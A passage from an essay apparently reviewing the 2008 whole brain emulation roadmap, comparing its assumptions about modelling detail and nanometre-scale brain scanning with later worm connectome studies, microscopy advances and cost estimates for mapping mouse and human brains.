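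Fiala thought that an emulation probably needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one person's brain, while other participants thought this would take at least level 5. He expected to need level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, messenger molecules inside cells, changes in proteins and the randomness of synapses contribute to the brain's computations.

The poll is weak evidence about brains. It had about a dozen respondents at most, and the roadmap gives neither the question nor the size of the majority. Computational neuroscientists mostly build models at levels 4 and 5, so they know the successes at those levels best, and in 2007 nobody had a working emulation of any animal to check a guess against. The spread of the answers is more informative than the consensus, because level 9 requires enormously more data and computing than level 4. Even so, the poll is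 why the roadmap concentrates on levels 4 to 6 and on a scanning resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

### The table of complications

Brains may process information in other ways besides sending spikes through synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom list thirteen complications, with an informal estimate of how likely an emulation is to need each one and how hard it would be to include. Three of them (quantum computation, analogue computation and true randomness) they rate very unlikely, for the reasons in the previous section. These are the other ten:

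| Complication | Likelihood of being necessary | Difficulty if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Likely | Minor: some extra tissue to scan |
| Synaptic adaptation | Very likely | Minor: extra variables and parameters |
| Unknown neurotransmitters and neuromodulators | Very likely | Minor: similar to the known ones |
| Unknown ion channels | Very likely | Minor: similar to the known ones |
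| Volume transmission | Somewhat likely | Medium: models of diffusion and fine-scale geometry |
| Body chemistry | Somewhat likely | Medium: models of metabolism, and data for them |
| New neurons and remodelling | Somewhat likely | Medium: models of cell mechanics and growth |
| Glia | Possible | Minor: more compartments, but probably slower ones |
| Ephaptic effects | Possible | Medium: a fairly fine electromagnetic simulation |
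| Dynamical state | Very unlikely | Profound: would rule out most proposed scanning methods |

Synaptic adaptation is a temporary strengthening or weakening of a synapse after repeated firing. Many models already include it, which adds one to three variables per synapse. Dynamical state means the brain's activity at the moment of scanning. The recoveries of coma patients suggest that a brain can do without it.

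In volume transmission, a chemical spreads through the fluid between cells instead of crossing a synapse. The space between cells makes up about a fifth of the brain's volume. Nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes, can travel 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres from the cell that releases it. (The roadmap has "nitrous oxide", which is a different gas.) Dopamine released at a single synapse may be detectable 0.02 millimetres away, according to simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom cite.

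Ephaptic effects are purely electrical. The current from one neuron's spike passes through its neighbours and makes them more likely or less likely to fire. Most of the brain has too much fluid and insulation for this to happen except locally. If these effects did matter, the software would have to divide the brain into about 1.4 × 10¹² blocks, each a hundredth of a millimetre wide. Storing the blocks would take only about ten terabytes, but updating them would take about as much computation as a detailed compartment model of every neuron and glial cell.

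Adult brains grow new neurons in only a few regions, and the process takes more than a week, so an emulation meant to run for a few days could ignore it. Remodelling is harder to ignore because some of the spines on which synapses sit change within hours or days, and Sandberg and Bostrom think this is probably important for learning. The detail an emulation needs therefore depends partly on how long it must remain useful. An emulation meant to do a job for years has to include slow processes that a laboratory demonstration could leave out.

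Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Waves of calcium travel through networks of glia and affect nearby neurons, though biologists long thought glia only supported neurons. If an emulation had to represent each glial cell individually, as it does each neuron, it would need at least ten times as much storage. Sandberg and Bostrom call the difficulty minor because glial processes take seconds and would increase the computation much less, but this seems to understate the storage problem.

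Each rating in the table looks reasonable alone, but a plan that leaves out every complication rated merely possible would probably leave out something necessary. Four of the complications are rated "somewhat likely" or "possible" and of medium difficulty. If each had an even chance of being necessary, and the chances were independent, there would be only about a 6% chance that an emulation could do without all four. This is only an illustration, because the roadmap doesn't give numerical probabilities for its ratings.

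The rating for unknown neuromodulators was better supported than most. Biologists in 2008 knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Most of the undiscovered ones presumably act on receptors whose genes had already been identified in the human genome. In 2003, the molecules that bind to some 150 to 200 of these receptors were still unknown. Biologists were matching seven or eight receptors a year to their molecules, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected the work to take about twenty years and to reveal around fifty more transmitters. They allowed for surprises, such as the then-recent discovery that protons act as a signal in a worm's rhythmic defecation.

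### Testing a wiring diagram

The best later test of these estimates comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. If an emulation needed little more than wiring, this should have become obvious in the worm.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The worms had added genes that made their neurons react to light and glow more brightly when calcium, a sign of activity, rose inside them. In 113 worms, they stimulated a neuron every thirty seconds for up to forty minutes. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these, about 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

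They then simulated the same experiment from the wiring diagram. They based the strength of each connection on published synapse counts, estimated its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) from gene activity, and made standard assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons for which the simulation predicted a large response did tend to show larger ones. Over all pairs, however, its R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than predicting the average response every time. Many pairs with a direct synapse showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly where the simulation predicted almost nothing.

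One possible explanation is that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths, since the number of synapses between two neurons is a poor guide to how strongly one affects the other. Randi and colleagues therefore adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor.

Randi and colleagues then repeated the measurements in 18 mutant worms that cannot properly release the contents of dense-core vesicles. These packets inside neurons hold monoamines, such as dopamine, and neuropeptides, which are short protein fragments that act as signals. Neurons release much of this material away from synapses, so it does not follow the wiring. The mutants had a smaller share of working connections, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram, though still not well. In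 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in ordinary worms but reliably failed to respond in mutants. The researchers regard these pairs as candidates for communication entirely outside synapses, and think there are probably others.

A neuron called RID is the clearest example. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the wiring diagram predicts that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, will not respond to it. All three responded strongly in ordinary worms and weakly or not at all in mutants. They also have receptors for the peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of four worms whose wiring biologists have mapped.

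These signals were also surprisingly fast. In the 53 pairs, they took about as long as signals between other pairs, and some took less than a second. Neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slow influences on a neuron's general readiness to fire.

One reason for caution is that the extra genes made the worms sluggish (they crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, against 0.15 for normal worms), and Randi and colleagues immobilised them for the recordings. Another is that some of the disagreement may come from bad assumptions in the simulation. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes another attempt to reconcile wiring and activity, using a noisy linear model with a sparse set of synaptic strengths, fitted to similar recordings. Wiring also clearly predicts some things. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*,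 the neurons with the most connections are strongly related to activity across the whole brain, and inhibiting several of them disrupts that activity. How wiring, activity and behaviour are related remains unresolved.

Another of Randi and colleagues' results counts against the idea that the worm needs a finer level of emulation than level 4. They compared several ways of predicting which neurons are active together when nobody is stimulating the worm. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, and the simulation based on wiring did somewhat better. The best predictions came from a fairly coarse simulation that used better data, the measured responses alone. It contained only a rule for how activity in one neuron changes activity in another, with no chemistry or ion channels.

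This suggests separating two questions that the scale of levels tends to combine: how much detail the running model needs, and how much a scan has to record before anyone can set the model's parameters. The worm results are strong evidence that a map of synapses records too little, but much weaker evidence that neurons need a more detailed model. The same gap exists in flies. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the wiring shows the paths by which neurons can affect one another but not how strongly they do.

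### Signals without wires

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, estimated how many unwired connections the worm's neuropeptides form. They started from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 possible pairings of peptide and receptor, and kept those in which a low concentration of the peptide activated the receptor. They used data on gene activity to identify which neurons make each peptide and receptor, and electron microscopy to determine where those neurons run. Their map links two neurons if one makes a peptide, the other has a receptor for it, and both have branches in the same bundle of nerve fibres.

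On this cautious rule, the map contains 34% of all possible links between neurons. If peptides can drift anywhere within the same part of the body, such as the head, the figure is 44%. For synapses it is 2.5%. Only 1,522 pairs of neurons have both a synapse and a peptide link, about 5% of the pairs that peptides connect under the cautious rule. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) also includes monoamines, and reports that the average neuron has about 79 partners outside synapses and about 8 through chemical and electrical synapses. An earlier map, *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, covered monoamines by comparing the locations of sixteen receptors with the synaptic targets of the neurons that release monoamines.

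Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues also checked whether peptides carry signals only between neurons that touch. They looked at 23 receptors that each respond to a single peptide. For 21 of these, at least one neuron with the receptor touches no neuron that makes the peptide, so the receptor would have no use there unless the peptide could travel. The worm's two CAN neurons are an extreme case, because they have no chemical synapses. An emulation built from a map of chemical synapses would leave them disconnected, yet the worm dies without them. The peptide map shows strong links in both directions between these neurons and the rest of the nervous system.

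This map shows possible signals, though, most of which nobody has observed. A mapped link may carry no important signal, and Randi and colleagues' 53 candidate pairs are a tiny fraction of the links on the map. But the map covers only 51 of the worm's roughly 150 known or suspected peptide receptors, so the full network is probably denser.

For the worm at least, volume transmission now looks close to certain to be necessary, though the roadmap rated this only "somewhat likely". The roadmap also seems wrong to call unknown neuromodulators a "minor" difficulty, because identifying a new messenger is easier than learning the other things a modeller needs to know: which cells release it, how far it spreads, which cells have receptors for it and what it does to them. A scan that shows only the shapes of cells reveals little of this. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations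 of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, found that some neurons change which behaviour their activity reflects depending on the animal's state, so a single fixed set of connection strengths probably won't be enough either.

It is less clear how much of this applies to people. Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may suit a very small animal especially well, and that in a larger brain peptides might act more slowly, more weakly or over only part of the distance. But Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that most and perhaps all neurons in the mouse cortex make several neuropeptides and several receptors for them. Mammals clearly use these signals, though nobody knows how precisely a model of a mammal's brain would have to place them.

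### Inside the neuron, and around it

The worm *C. elegans* is a poor guide to how much detail each neuron needs, because most of its neurons respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and they have far simpler shapes than human neurons. Even so, Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, found that some extra detail helped. They fitted simulations of the worm's nervous system to recordings of its activity, then tested how well the simulations predicted the activity of neurons left out of the fitting. Simulations restricted to the known wiring predicted it better than unrestricted ones. Predictions were also better when the effect of a synapse depended on the receiving neuron's voltage, as it does in real neurons, than when it did not.

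Sandberg and Bostrom already doubted in 2008 that a mammalian neuron could be modeled as a single point. Inputs that arrive close together on a dendrite can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, so parts of one neuron can act as small networks. According to a review they cite, models with just a few compartments can do most of the computation known to be biologically relevant, except possibly some of the computation in dendrites. That would put the level of detail needed somewhere between level 4 and a full level 5 model.

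Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one large cell from the cortex, predicting its spikes to the nearest millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed from the simulation a type of receptor that is largely responsible for the outsized effect of neighbouring inputs, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The simple add-and-fire unit of level 4 is therefore too crude for this cell, provided that the detailed simulation resembles the real cell. But the artificial network produced the right spikes without calculating the voltage in each compartment, so there may be scale separation inside the neuron at a level that the roadmap's list does not include.

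The need to learn is a reason to emulate the brain at a finer level. An emulation whose synapses could not change would be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories, and about 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom thought much of this machinery might be redundant, with many reactions serving a few core functions, and that models with a handful of variables per synapse would cover most of what experimenters observe. If they were wrong, an emulation would have to model the chemistry of every synapse, as at level 6 and finer levels. Long-term memory also requires changes in gene activity, which appears only at level 7. Those changes take minutes or hours, so a modeller could update them rarely, but Sandberg and Bostrom said nobody knew whether a shortcut could replace them. This seems more likely to matter for a copy of a person than any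 other detail a level-4 model omits.

The case for including glia has become stronger since 2008. In *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, Mu, Bennett and colleagues (2019) put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. Calcium built up in glial cells over the failed attempts, and the fish eventually gave up. When the researchers interfered with those cells, the fish were less likely to stop. A model of the neurons alone would miss the cause of this behaviour. The process is slow, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected, and it may not require much detail in each glial cell. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the functional importance of glia, neuromodulators and particular proteins as poorly understood, and most models still leave out neuromodulation.

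### What would settle it

To apply Sandberg and Bostrom's test for scale separation to level 4, researchers could build models of one animal at levels 4, 5 and 6 from the same data, then compare how well they predict responses to stimulations not used in the fitting. Many pairs of worm neurons respond differently from one trial to the next, so level 4 would be enough if its errors were no larger than this variability and the finer models did no better. The result would have to hold when the animal was hungry or asleep, and after it had learned something, because the chemistry that level 4 leaves out should matter most then.

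A bad fit alone would not show that level 4 has too little detail, because the model might fail for lack of connections. It should first get extra links for peptides and freely fitted strengths. If it still failed, and a finer model built on the same connections succeeded, the missing detail would explain the failure. Randi and colleagues did only part of this test, since they fitted the strengths but did not compare levels. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* contains a small version of the comparison with the living animal. The modellers stimulated a core set of simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with the 2023 atlas. Without stimulation, the simulated neurons settled into a state that favours crawling forwards, a bias that earlier research had also found in the worm's network.

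The main obstacle to a full test is that researchers very rarely have both activity recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. The maps that exist also usually lack the molecular information that levels 5 and 6 require. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends collecting all three kinds of data in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies before anyone spends heavily on mammals, which seems the right order.

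Fiala and some of the other participants disagreed about whether level 4 can capture an individual, and success with pooled data would not settle that question. The worm atlas averages over 113 animals, and its wiring diagrams come from different animals. A model built this way might behave like a worm in general but contain nothing that any particular worm had learned. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing for this by training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation gives the trained response.

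## Scanning a brain at nanometre resolution

An emulation needs the brain's wiring, whatever chemistry it also turns out to need. The finest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, as are the necks of some spines, the small knobs on dendrites where many synapses sit. If an image shows such an axon as a single dot, anyone tracing it will soon lose it among the neighbours packed around it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask for a resolution of 5 nanometres in at least two directions, which puts about ten voxels (volume elements) across the thinnest axon.

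The third dimension is coarser because most of the methods discussed in the roadmap involve slicing the tissue and photographing each slice, so a voxel is as deep as the slice is thick. The machines of 2008 cut slices about 50 nanometres thick, which gives a voxel of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers who map brains now usually ask for 10 to 20 nanometres in every direction. Cubes of 10 nanometres would require slightly more voxels than the roadmap's, since each has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres rather than 1,250. Cubes of 20 nanometres would require about a sixth as many voxels as the roadmap's.

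An ordinary light microscope cannot separate objects closer together than about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can, but only in dead tissue.

### Why the scan would destroy the brain

According to an appendix to the roadmap, a scanner that left its subject alive would have to form images through 150 millimetres of brain without depositing harmful energy or disturbing the activity it was recording. It would also have to cope with movement. In cats, each heartbeat shifts the brain by 0.11 to 0.27 millimetres, thousands of times the width of a thin axon, and breathing shifts it further. The tissue stays still for only 5 to 20 milliseconds at a time.

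Sandberg and Bostrom rule out light, which cannot form a sharp image at that distance, and X-rays, which would do too much damage at the necessary intensity. That leaves magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which hospital brain scanners use. Halving the width of an MRI voxel cuts the signal-to-noise ratio to an eighth, and the random drift of water molecules in living tissue limits resolution to 7.7 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). A cube that wide has the volume of about 365 million of the roadmap's voxels. One group had reached 3 to 4 micrometres with tiny receiver coils, but each image took thirty hours.

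The other possibility is to scan from inside the brain. An MRI coil on a catheter could travel through the larger blood vessels, but much of the brain is too far from any of them. More speculatively, a trillion microscopic machines might sit in or on the neurons and send out data through a network of fibres. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41% of the brain's blood volume, and might obstruct blood flow. Nobody has built such machines, so it is unknown whether this would work.

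Sandberg and Bostrom chose destructive scanning as the simplest approach because a dead brain keeps still and technicians can freeze it, stain it, irradiate it and cut it up. The scan would be done either immediately after death or on a brain preserved at low temperature. Their judgement still holds, since all wiring maps at the level of synapses come from dead tissue.

### Preserving and staining

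Before slicing a brain, laboratories treat it with several chemicals that must leave its structure intact. They usually pump a fixative through the animal's blood vessels as they kill it, which locks the proteins in place before the cells decay. They then soak the tissue in osmium or another heavy metal. The metal sticks to cell membranes and scatters electrons, so the membranes stand out in electron microscope images. Finally, they replace the water with a resin, which hardens into a block that a diamond knife can cut.

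The stain has to soak in evenly, which becomes harder as the sample grows. *The mind of a mouse*, a 2020 paper proposing a map of the whole mouse brain, lists evenly staining nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue among the unsolved problems. A human brain is more than a thousand times that size. The obvious solution is to cut the brain into slabs first, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes slabs a millimetre thick as routine. However, smooth cuts are harder to make in larger brains, and a long axon may cross many cuts. If each cut destroys a little tissue, somebody has to match the axons on one side to their continuations on the other.

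Preservation has probably advanced more than Sandberg and Bostrom could have assumed. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit led by Kenneth Hayworth, awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain, two years after a similar prize for a rabbit's. The winners pumped a strong fixative and then an antifreeze into the brain, and stored it far below freezing. The judges examined samples under electron microscopes and found the synapses well preserved. This is good evidence that fine structure can survive in a large brain, but weaker evidence about the receptors and messenger molecules that an emulation may also need, since membranes can look perfect in an electron microscope even if the chemistry has changed. Human deaths are also harder to plan for than those of laboratory animals, and tissue can deteriorate during any delay before the fixative arrives.

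### Cutting and photographing

Electron microscopes come in two main types. A transmission microscope sends electrons through a very thin slice and records the whole image at once. A scanning microscope sweeps a beam across a surface and builds up the image one point at a time from the electrons that bounce back.

Biologists mapped the worm *C. elegans* in the 1980s by cutting it into slices and photographing them with a transmission microscope. The slices float off the knife onto a small trough of water, and a technician scoops them up with an eyelash and lays them on fragile metal grids. Sandberg and Bostrom considered this manual method out of the question for large volumes.

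Block-face microscopy images the top of the block, so the slices never have to be handled. A knife inside a scanning microscope shaves off 50 to 70 nanometres, the microscope images the fresh surface, and the cycle repeats. Since the block stays in place, successive images line up to within 10 nanometres. A variant replaces the knife with a beam of gallium ions that wears away 30 to 50 nanometres at a time. This gives sharper images but only works on blocks about a tenth of a millimetre wide.

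The drawback is that each cut destroys the layer just scanned, so the microscope has only one chance to record it at full resolution. Scanning is also slow because the stain is weak while the tissue is still in a block. The beam must stay on each point for about ten millionths of a second to get a clear signal, a rate of 100,000 points a second (100 kilohertz).

Hayworth and his colleagues at Harvard had built a prototype that kept the slices, the Automatic Tape-Collecting Lathe Ultramicrotome (ATLUM). It works like a lathe:

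1. A technician mounts a strip of tissue, one or two millimetres wide and ten long, on a steel axle.
2. The axle turns steadily while a diamond knife peels off one slice per revolution. Sensors keep the knife within about 10 nanometres of its intended position, so the slices can be thinner than 40 nanometres.
3. Each slice slides onto water and straight onto a moving plastic tape, which catches its front edge while the knife is still cutting the back.
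4. Technicians stain the tape with heavy metals and put it in a scanning microscope.

Thin slices stain better than a block, so the beam needs only a millionth of a second per point, a tenth of the time a block needs. The tape also preserves the slices permanently, so a researcher can image them coarsely, find an interesting neuron, and return to photograph only the places where that neuron goes. Hayworth supplied some of the roadmap's text on electron microscopy, so it is unsurprising that his machine does well in the comparison, but the arithmetic is sound.

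Bruce McCormick's knife-edge scanning microscope was an optical instrument whose diamond knife illuminated each slice as it cut, while a microscope above the knife recorded the slice. At 200 million pixels a second, it could cover a whole mouse brain in about a hundred hours and produce only 15 terabytes of data. It was that fast because its pixels were 0.3 micrometres wide, six times the width of the thinnest axons. It could follow blood vessels and pick out individual cells, but it could not map synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless wrote that either this microscope or ATLUM should make a detailed connectome possible "in the very near future", which was never realistic for McCormick's instrument.

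None of these methods reveals much chemistry. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes array tomography, then a new technique, as the most promising way to do that. A technician lays a row of slices on glass, adds glowing antibodies that stick to one kind of molecule, and photographs them with a light microscope. The technician washes the antibodies out, repeats the process for other molecules, and finally stains the slices with metal for an electron microscope. The other candidates ranged from beams of helium atoms to Ralph Merkle's 1994 proposal for tiny machines that would take the brain apart atom by atom over three years.

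### Ten cubic millimetres

Sandberg and Bostrom compare the machines by working through an experiment that neuroscientists might want to do. Some cells in the primary visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to lines at a particular angle, and in 2008 researchers still disagreed about the circuit responsible. A small emulation might settle the question, but it would require tracing parts of more than a hundred neurons, and their thousands of synapses, through about 10 cubic millimetres of tissue.

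A cubic millimetre is 10¹⁸ cubic nanometres, so the number of voxels is

10 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (5 × 5 × 50) = 8 × 10¹⁵.

At 100 kilohertz, a block-face microscope would take 8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years, to scan a brain (the roadmap rounds this to "on the order of 2,000"). At the one megahertz possible with ATLUM slices, it would take about 250 years (the roadmap gives 200).

ATLUM can avoid photographing the whole block at full resolution, because the experiment concerns only about a hundred neurons. Cutting the block into slices would take about three months at the speed the prototype had reached, and a coarse survey would take a few days. If the neurons of interest then occupied a thousandth of the volume, photographing them at full resolution would take another three months. A block-face microscope cannot be used this selectively, since it destroys each layer before anyone knows which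 parts matter.

### A whole brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres. Dividing this by the volume of the same voxel gives 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels, the figure Sandberg and Bostrom use to estimate scanning time. Two pages later they give 1.4 × 10²¹ for the same resolution. The second figure would be right for slices 40 nanometres thick, which may explain the difference.

With one byte per voxel, the images would fill 1.1 × 10²¹ bytes, or about a billion terabytes. The roadmap gives the same total, taken from a 2002 estimate by John Fiala, who assumed pixels half as wide but compressed the images. Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect anyone to store all the images. Software could extract the neurons from each batch and discard the images before the next batch arrived, and a library of slices would let someone check the results later.

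Scanning time was the larger problem, and Sandberg and Bostrom looked to computer chip makers for a solution. Several companies were developing machines that draw circuits with hundreds or thousands of electron beams at once, and such a machine is almost a scanning microscope. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a microscope with 1,000 beams, each running at one megahertz, could be built within ten years. It would record a billion voxels a second, and at that rate a single microscope would need 35,000 years to scan a human brain.

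They reach a figure of less than four years by assuming 1,000 such microscopes and full resolution for only a tenth of the brain, since coarser images would be enough for white matter (the long-distance cabling), the insides of cell bodies and similar regions. The slicing would take another 3.5 years with 1,000 ATLUM-like machines, each ten times as fast as the prototype.

The saving of nine tenths looks much too hopeful for an emulation, which needs every synapse, though it makes sense for following a hundred neurons. White matter makes up somewhat less than half of a human brain, and most of the rest is a dense tangle of thin branches where any spot may contain a synapse. A saving of half seems more plausible, and imaging would then take nearly twenty years even with all 1,000 microscopes.

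### Faster microscopes and larger samples

Multi-beam microscopes did arrive. The manufacturer Zeiss had one with 61 beams by 2015, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes the best current instruments as having 91. This is far short of 1,000, but each beam is about forty times as fast as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, so the peak speed of 3.6 billion voxels a second is well above their target. Allowing for the time spent changing samples and on repairs, the average over months of continuous use is 100 to 200 million. This table applies the roadmap's voxel to each speed:

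| Microscope | Voxels per second | 10 mm³ | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-face, 2008 | 100,000 | 2,500 years | 130,000 years | 350 million years |
| ATLUM slices, 2008 | 1 million | 250 years | 13,000 years | 35 million years |
| 1,000 beams, as hoped | 1 billion | 3 months | 13 years | 35,000 years |
| 91 beams, about 2025 | 200 million | 15 months | 63 years | 180,000 years |

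The gain since 2008 is a factor of 100 to 200, but one advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, plus about as much again for maintenance over three to five years. Only a handful of institutions have several of them.

In 2008 the largest volume cut with ATLUM was 0.1 cubic millimetres, and the largest cut with a block-face machine was less than 0.01. The largest samples are now about one cubic millimetre. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published images of one, a piece of human cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. A machine developed from Hayworth's had cut the slices. The images took up 1,400 terabytes. A whole human brain at that resolution would need about two billion terabytes, so Sandberg and Bostrom's storage figure was about right.

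The second sample is very close to the experiment they proposed. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched natural and artificial images, then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes and found more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The sample has a tenth of the volume of the roadmap's example and comes from a mouse, but it covers everything in that volume and includes the living cells' responses, which Sandberg and Bostrom had listed only as a possible extra.

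Whole-brain maps so far exist only for very small animals. By the roadmap's arithmetic, imaging a fruit fly's brain would have taken more than four years with a 2008 block-face microscope, and would take less than a day with a 91-beam microscope. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* describes the first complete map. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which contains more than 166,000 neurons according to the Portuguese-language news report *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

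Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, judge that mapping a mouse brain could soon be feasible but that mapping a human one is more distant. The main reason is size. They put the fly's brain at 0.0175 cubic millimetres, the mouse's at around 500 and the human's at about 1.2 million. The mouse's brain is therefore about 29,000 times as large as the fly's, and the human's about 2,400 times as large as the mouse's.

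### Swelling the tissue

Expansion microscopy, which dates from 2015, is the most important method that the roadmap does not mention. Researchers soak a piece of tissue in the ingredients of a gel, anchor the tissue's molecules to the gel and add water. The gel swells evenly in all directions and pulls the molecules apart, so details that were too close together for light to separate show up in an ordinary microscope. One round enlarges the tissue about fourfold, and repeated rounds can reach twentyfold or more. In one protocol, three successive gels enlarge mouse brain tissue 24-fold over four or five days, and the finest visible details are about 15 nanometres across in the original tissue.

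Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that such images are good enough for tracing neurons. Their method, LICONN, has a voxel of 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 nanometres, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* rates its accuracy as comparable to that of the best electron microscopy. The researchers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours with a standard light microscope, at 17 million voxels a second. The best average speed of a 91-beam electron microscope is about twelve times higher, but its voxels are smaller, so it covers only about five times as much tissue in the same time. It also costs millions of dollars. One LICONN microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, but buying a hundred is conceivable, and faster light microscopes exist.

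Expansion microscopy can also show some of the chemistry. Antibodies can label particular proteins in the same images, so LICONN distinguishes excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. It also shows gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which are usually hard to see with electron microscopes. This may matter more than the cost, because the wiring diagram alone predicts activity in the worm poorly. According to the Foresight Institute, David Dalrymple had already argued at its 2023 workshop that electron microscopy with membrane stains would not lead to uploading and that expansion with antibodies might.

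Expansion microscopy remains a method for small samples. Researchers typically start from slices 50 to 70 micrometres thick. A mouse brain contains well over a hundred of these, and each must swell without tearing or warping. Enlarging a brain twentyfold in each dimension would multiply its volume by 8,000, producing about four litres of gel for a mouse brain and about ten thousand litres for a human brain.

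### What a mouse brain would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published an estimate of what it would take to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, twenty microscopes would run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, and produce 500 petabytes of images. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's mistakes in tracing neurons, would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to seventeen years.

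The imaging part of Wellcome's estimate agrees with other evidence. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that the work would take twenty 91-beam microscopes four years, using 10-nanometre cubes. It also gives a running cost of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour per microscope, or $0.9 billion to $4.4 billion over Wellcome's hundred microscope-years. Wellcome's lower figure is still plausible for a project that buys its own machines, since twenty of the most expensive would cost $200 million and maintaining them would cost about the same. Estimates of the amount of data differ by a factor of two, with *The mind of a mouse* giving a million terabytes.

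Imaging is a small part of the total cost. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit that adapted the figures, adds $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the cells automatically. It says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but its own figures give a share between 86% and 95%. E11 Bio is developing a way to reduce proofreading by giving neurons molecular labels, so it has a reason to emphasise the cost of proofreading, but imaging is a small part of the total at either end of the range.

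Newer estimates are much lower. The Asimov Press essay, whose author also worked on the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, proposes about $100 million and five years for the complete map. That is at most half of what Wellcome allowed for imaging alone, and about a seventieth of Wellcome's lowest total for imaging and proofreading together. The proposal relies on expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's labels and better tracing software working together on a whole brain, which nobody has tried, so its estimate is best read as the cost if everything goes well. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* expects a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and about $1 billion, and describes E11 Bio's method as unproven at scale.

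### From mouse to human

If costs grew in proportion to volume, imaging a human brain would cost $480 billion to $720 billion, based on Wellcome's figure. Costs would surely fall at that scale, but they would have to fall a very long way. In a discussion of human brain uploading at the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain preservation company, said it was feasible to scan every synapse in the brain within a year for less than $100 million, according to the Foresight Institute. At the roadmap's resolution, a one-year scan would take about 180,000 of today's fastest electron microscopes, so what he described would require an instrument quite unlike any that exists.

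Some groups have settled for less detail. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, considers electron microscopy feasible for a whole mouse brain but impossible for a whole human brain, because of the quantity of data. It is working instead on a coarser map of the larger, insulated axons. SYNAPSE, an X-ray consortium, aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres. Both maps would show where the main nerve fibres run but not the synapses, so neither would be the complete scan that Sandberg and Bostrom list as criterion 1b.

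The amount of data alone may not make scanning a human brain impossible. A ten-year scan at full resolution would produce about 3.5 terabytes every second, but software could process the images as they arrived and then discard them, as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also mentions a compression tool that shrinks such images 128-fold. That would reduce the data for a human brain to about nine million terabytes, nine times the uncompressed estimate for a mouse. Compression would not speed up the imaging, though, and a thousand of today's best microscopes would still need about 180 years.

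## Turning images into a working model

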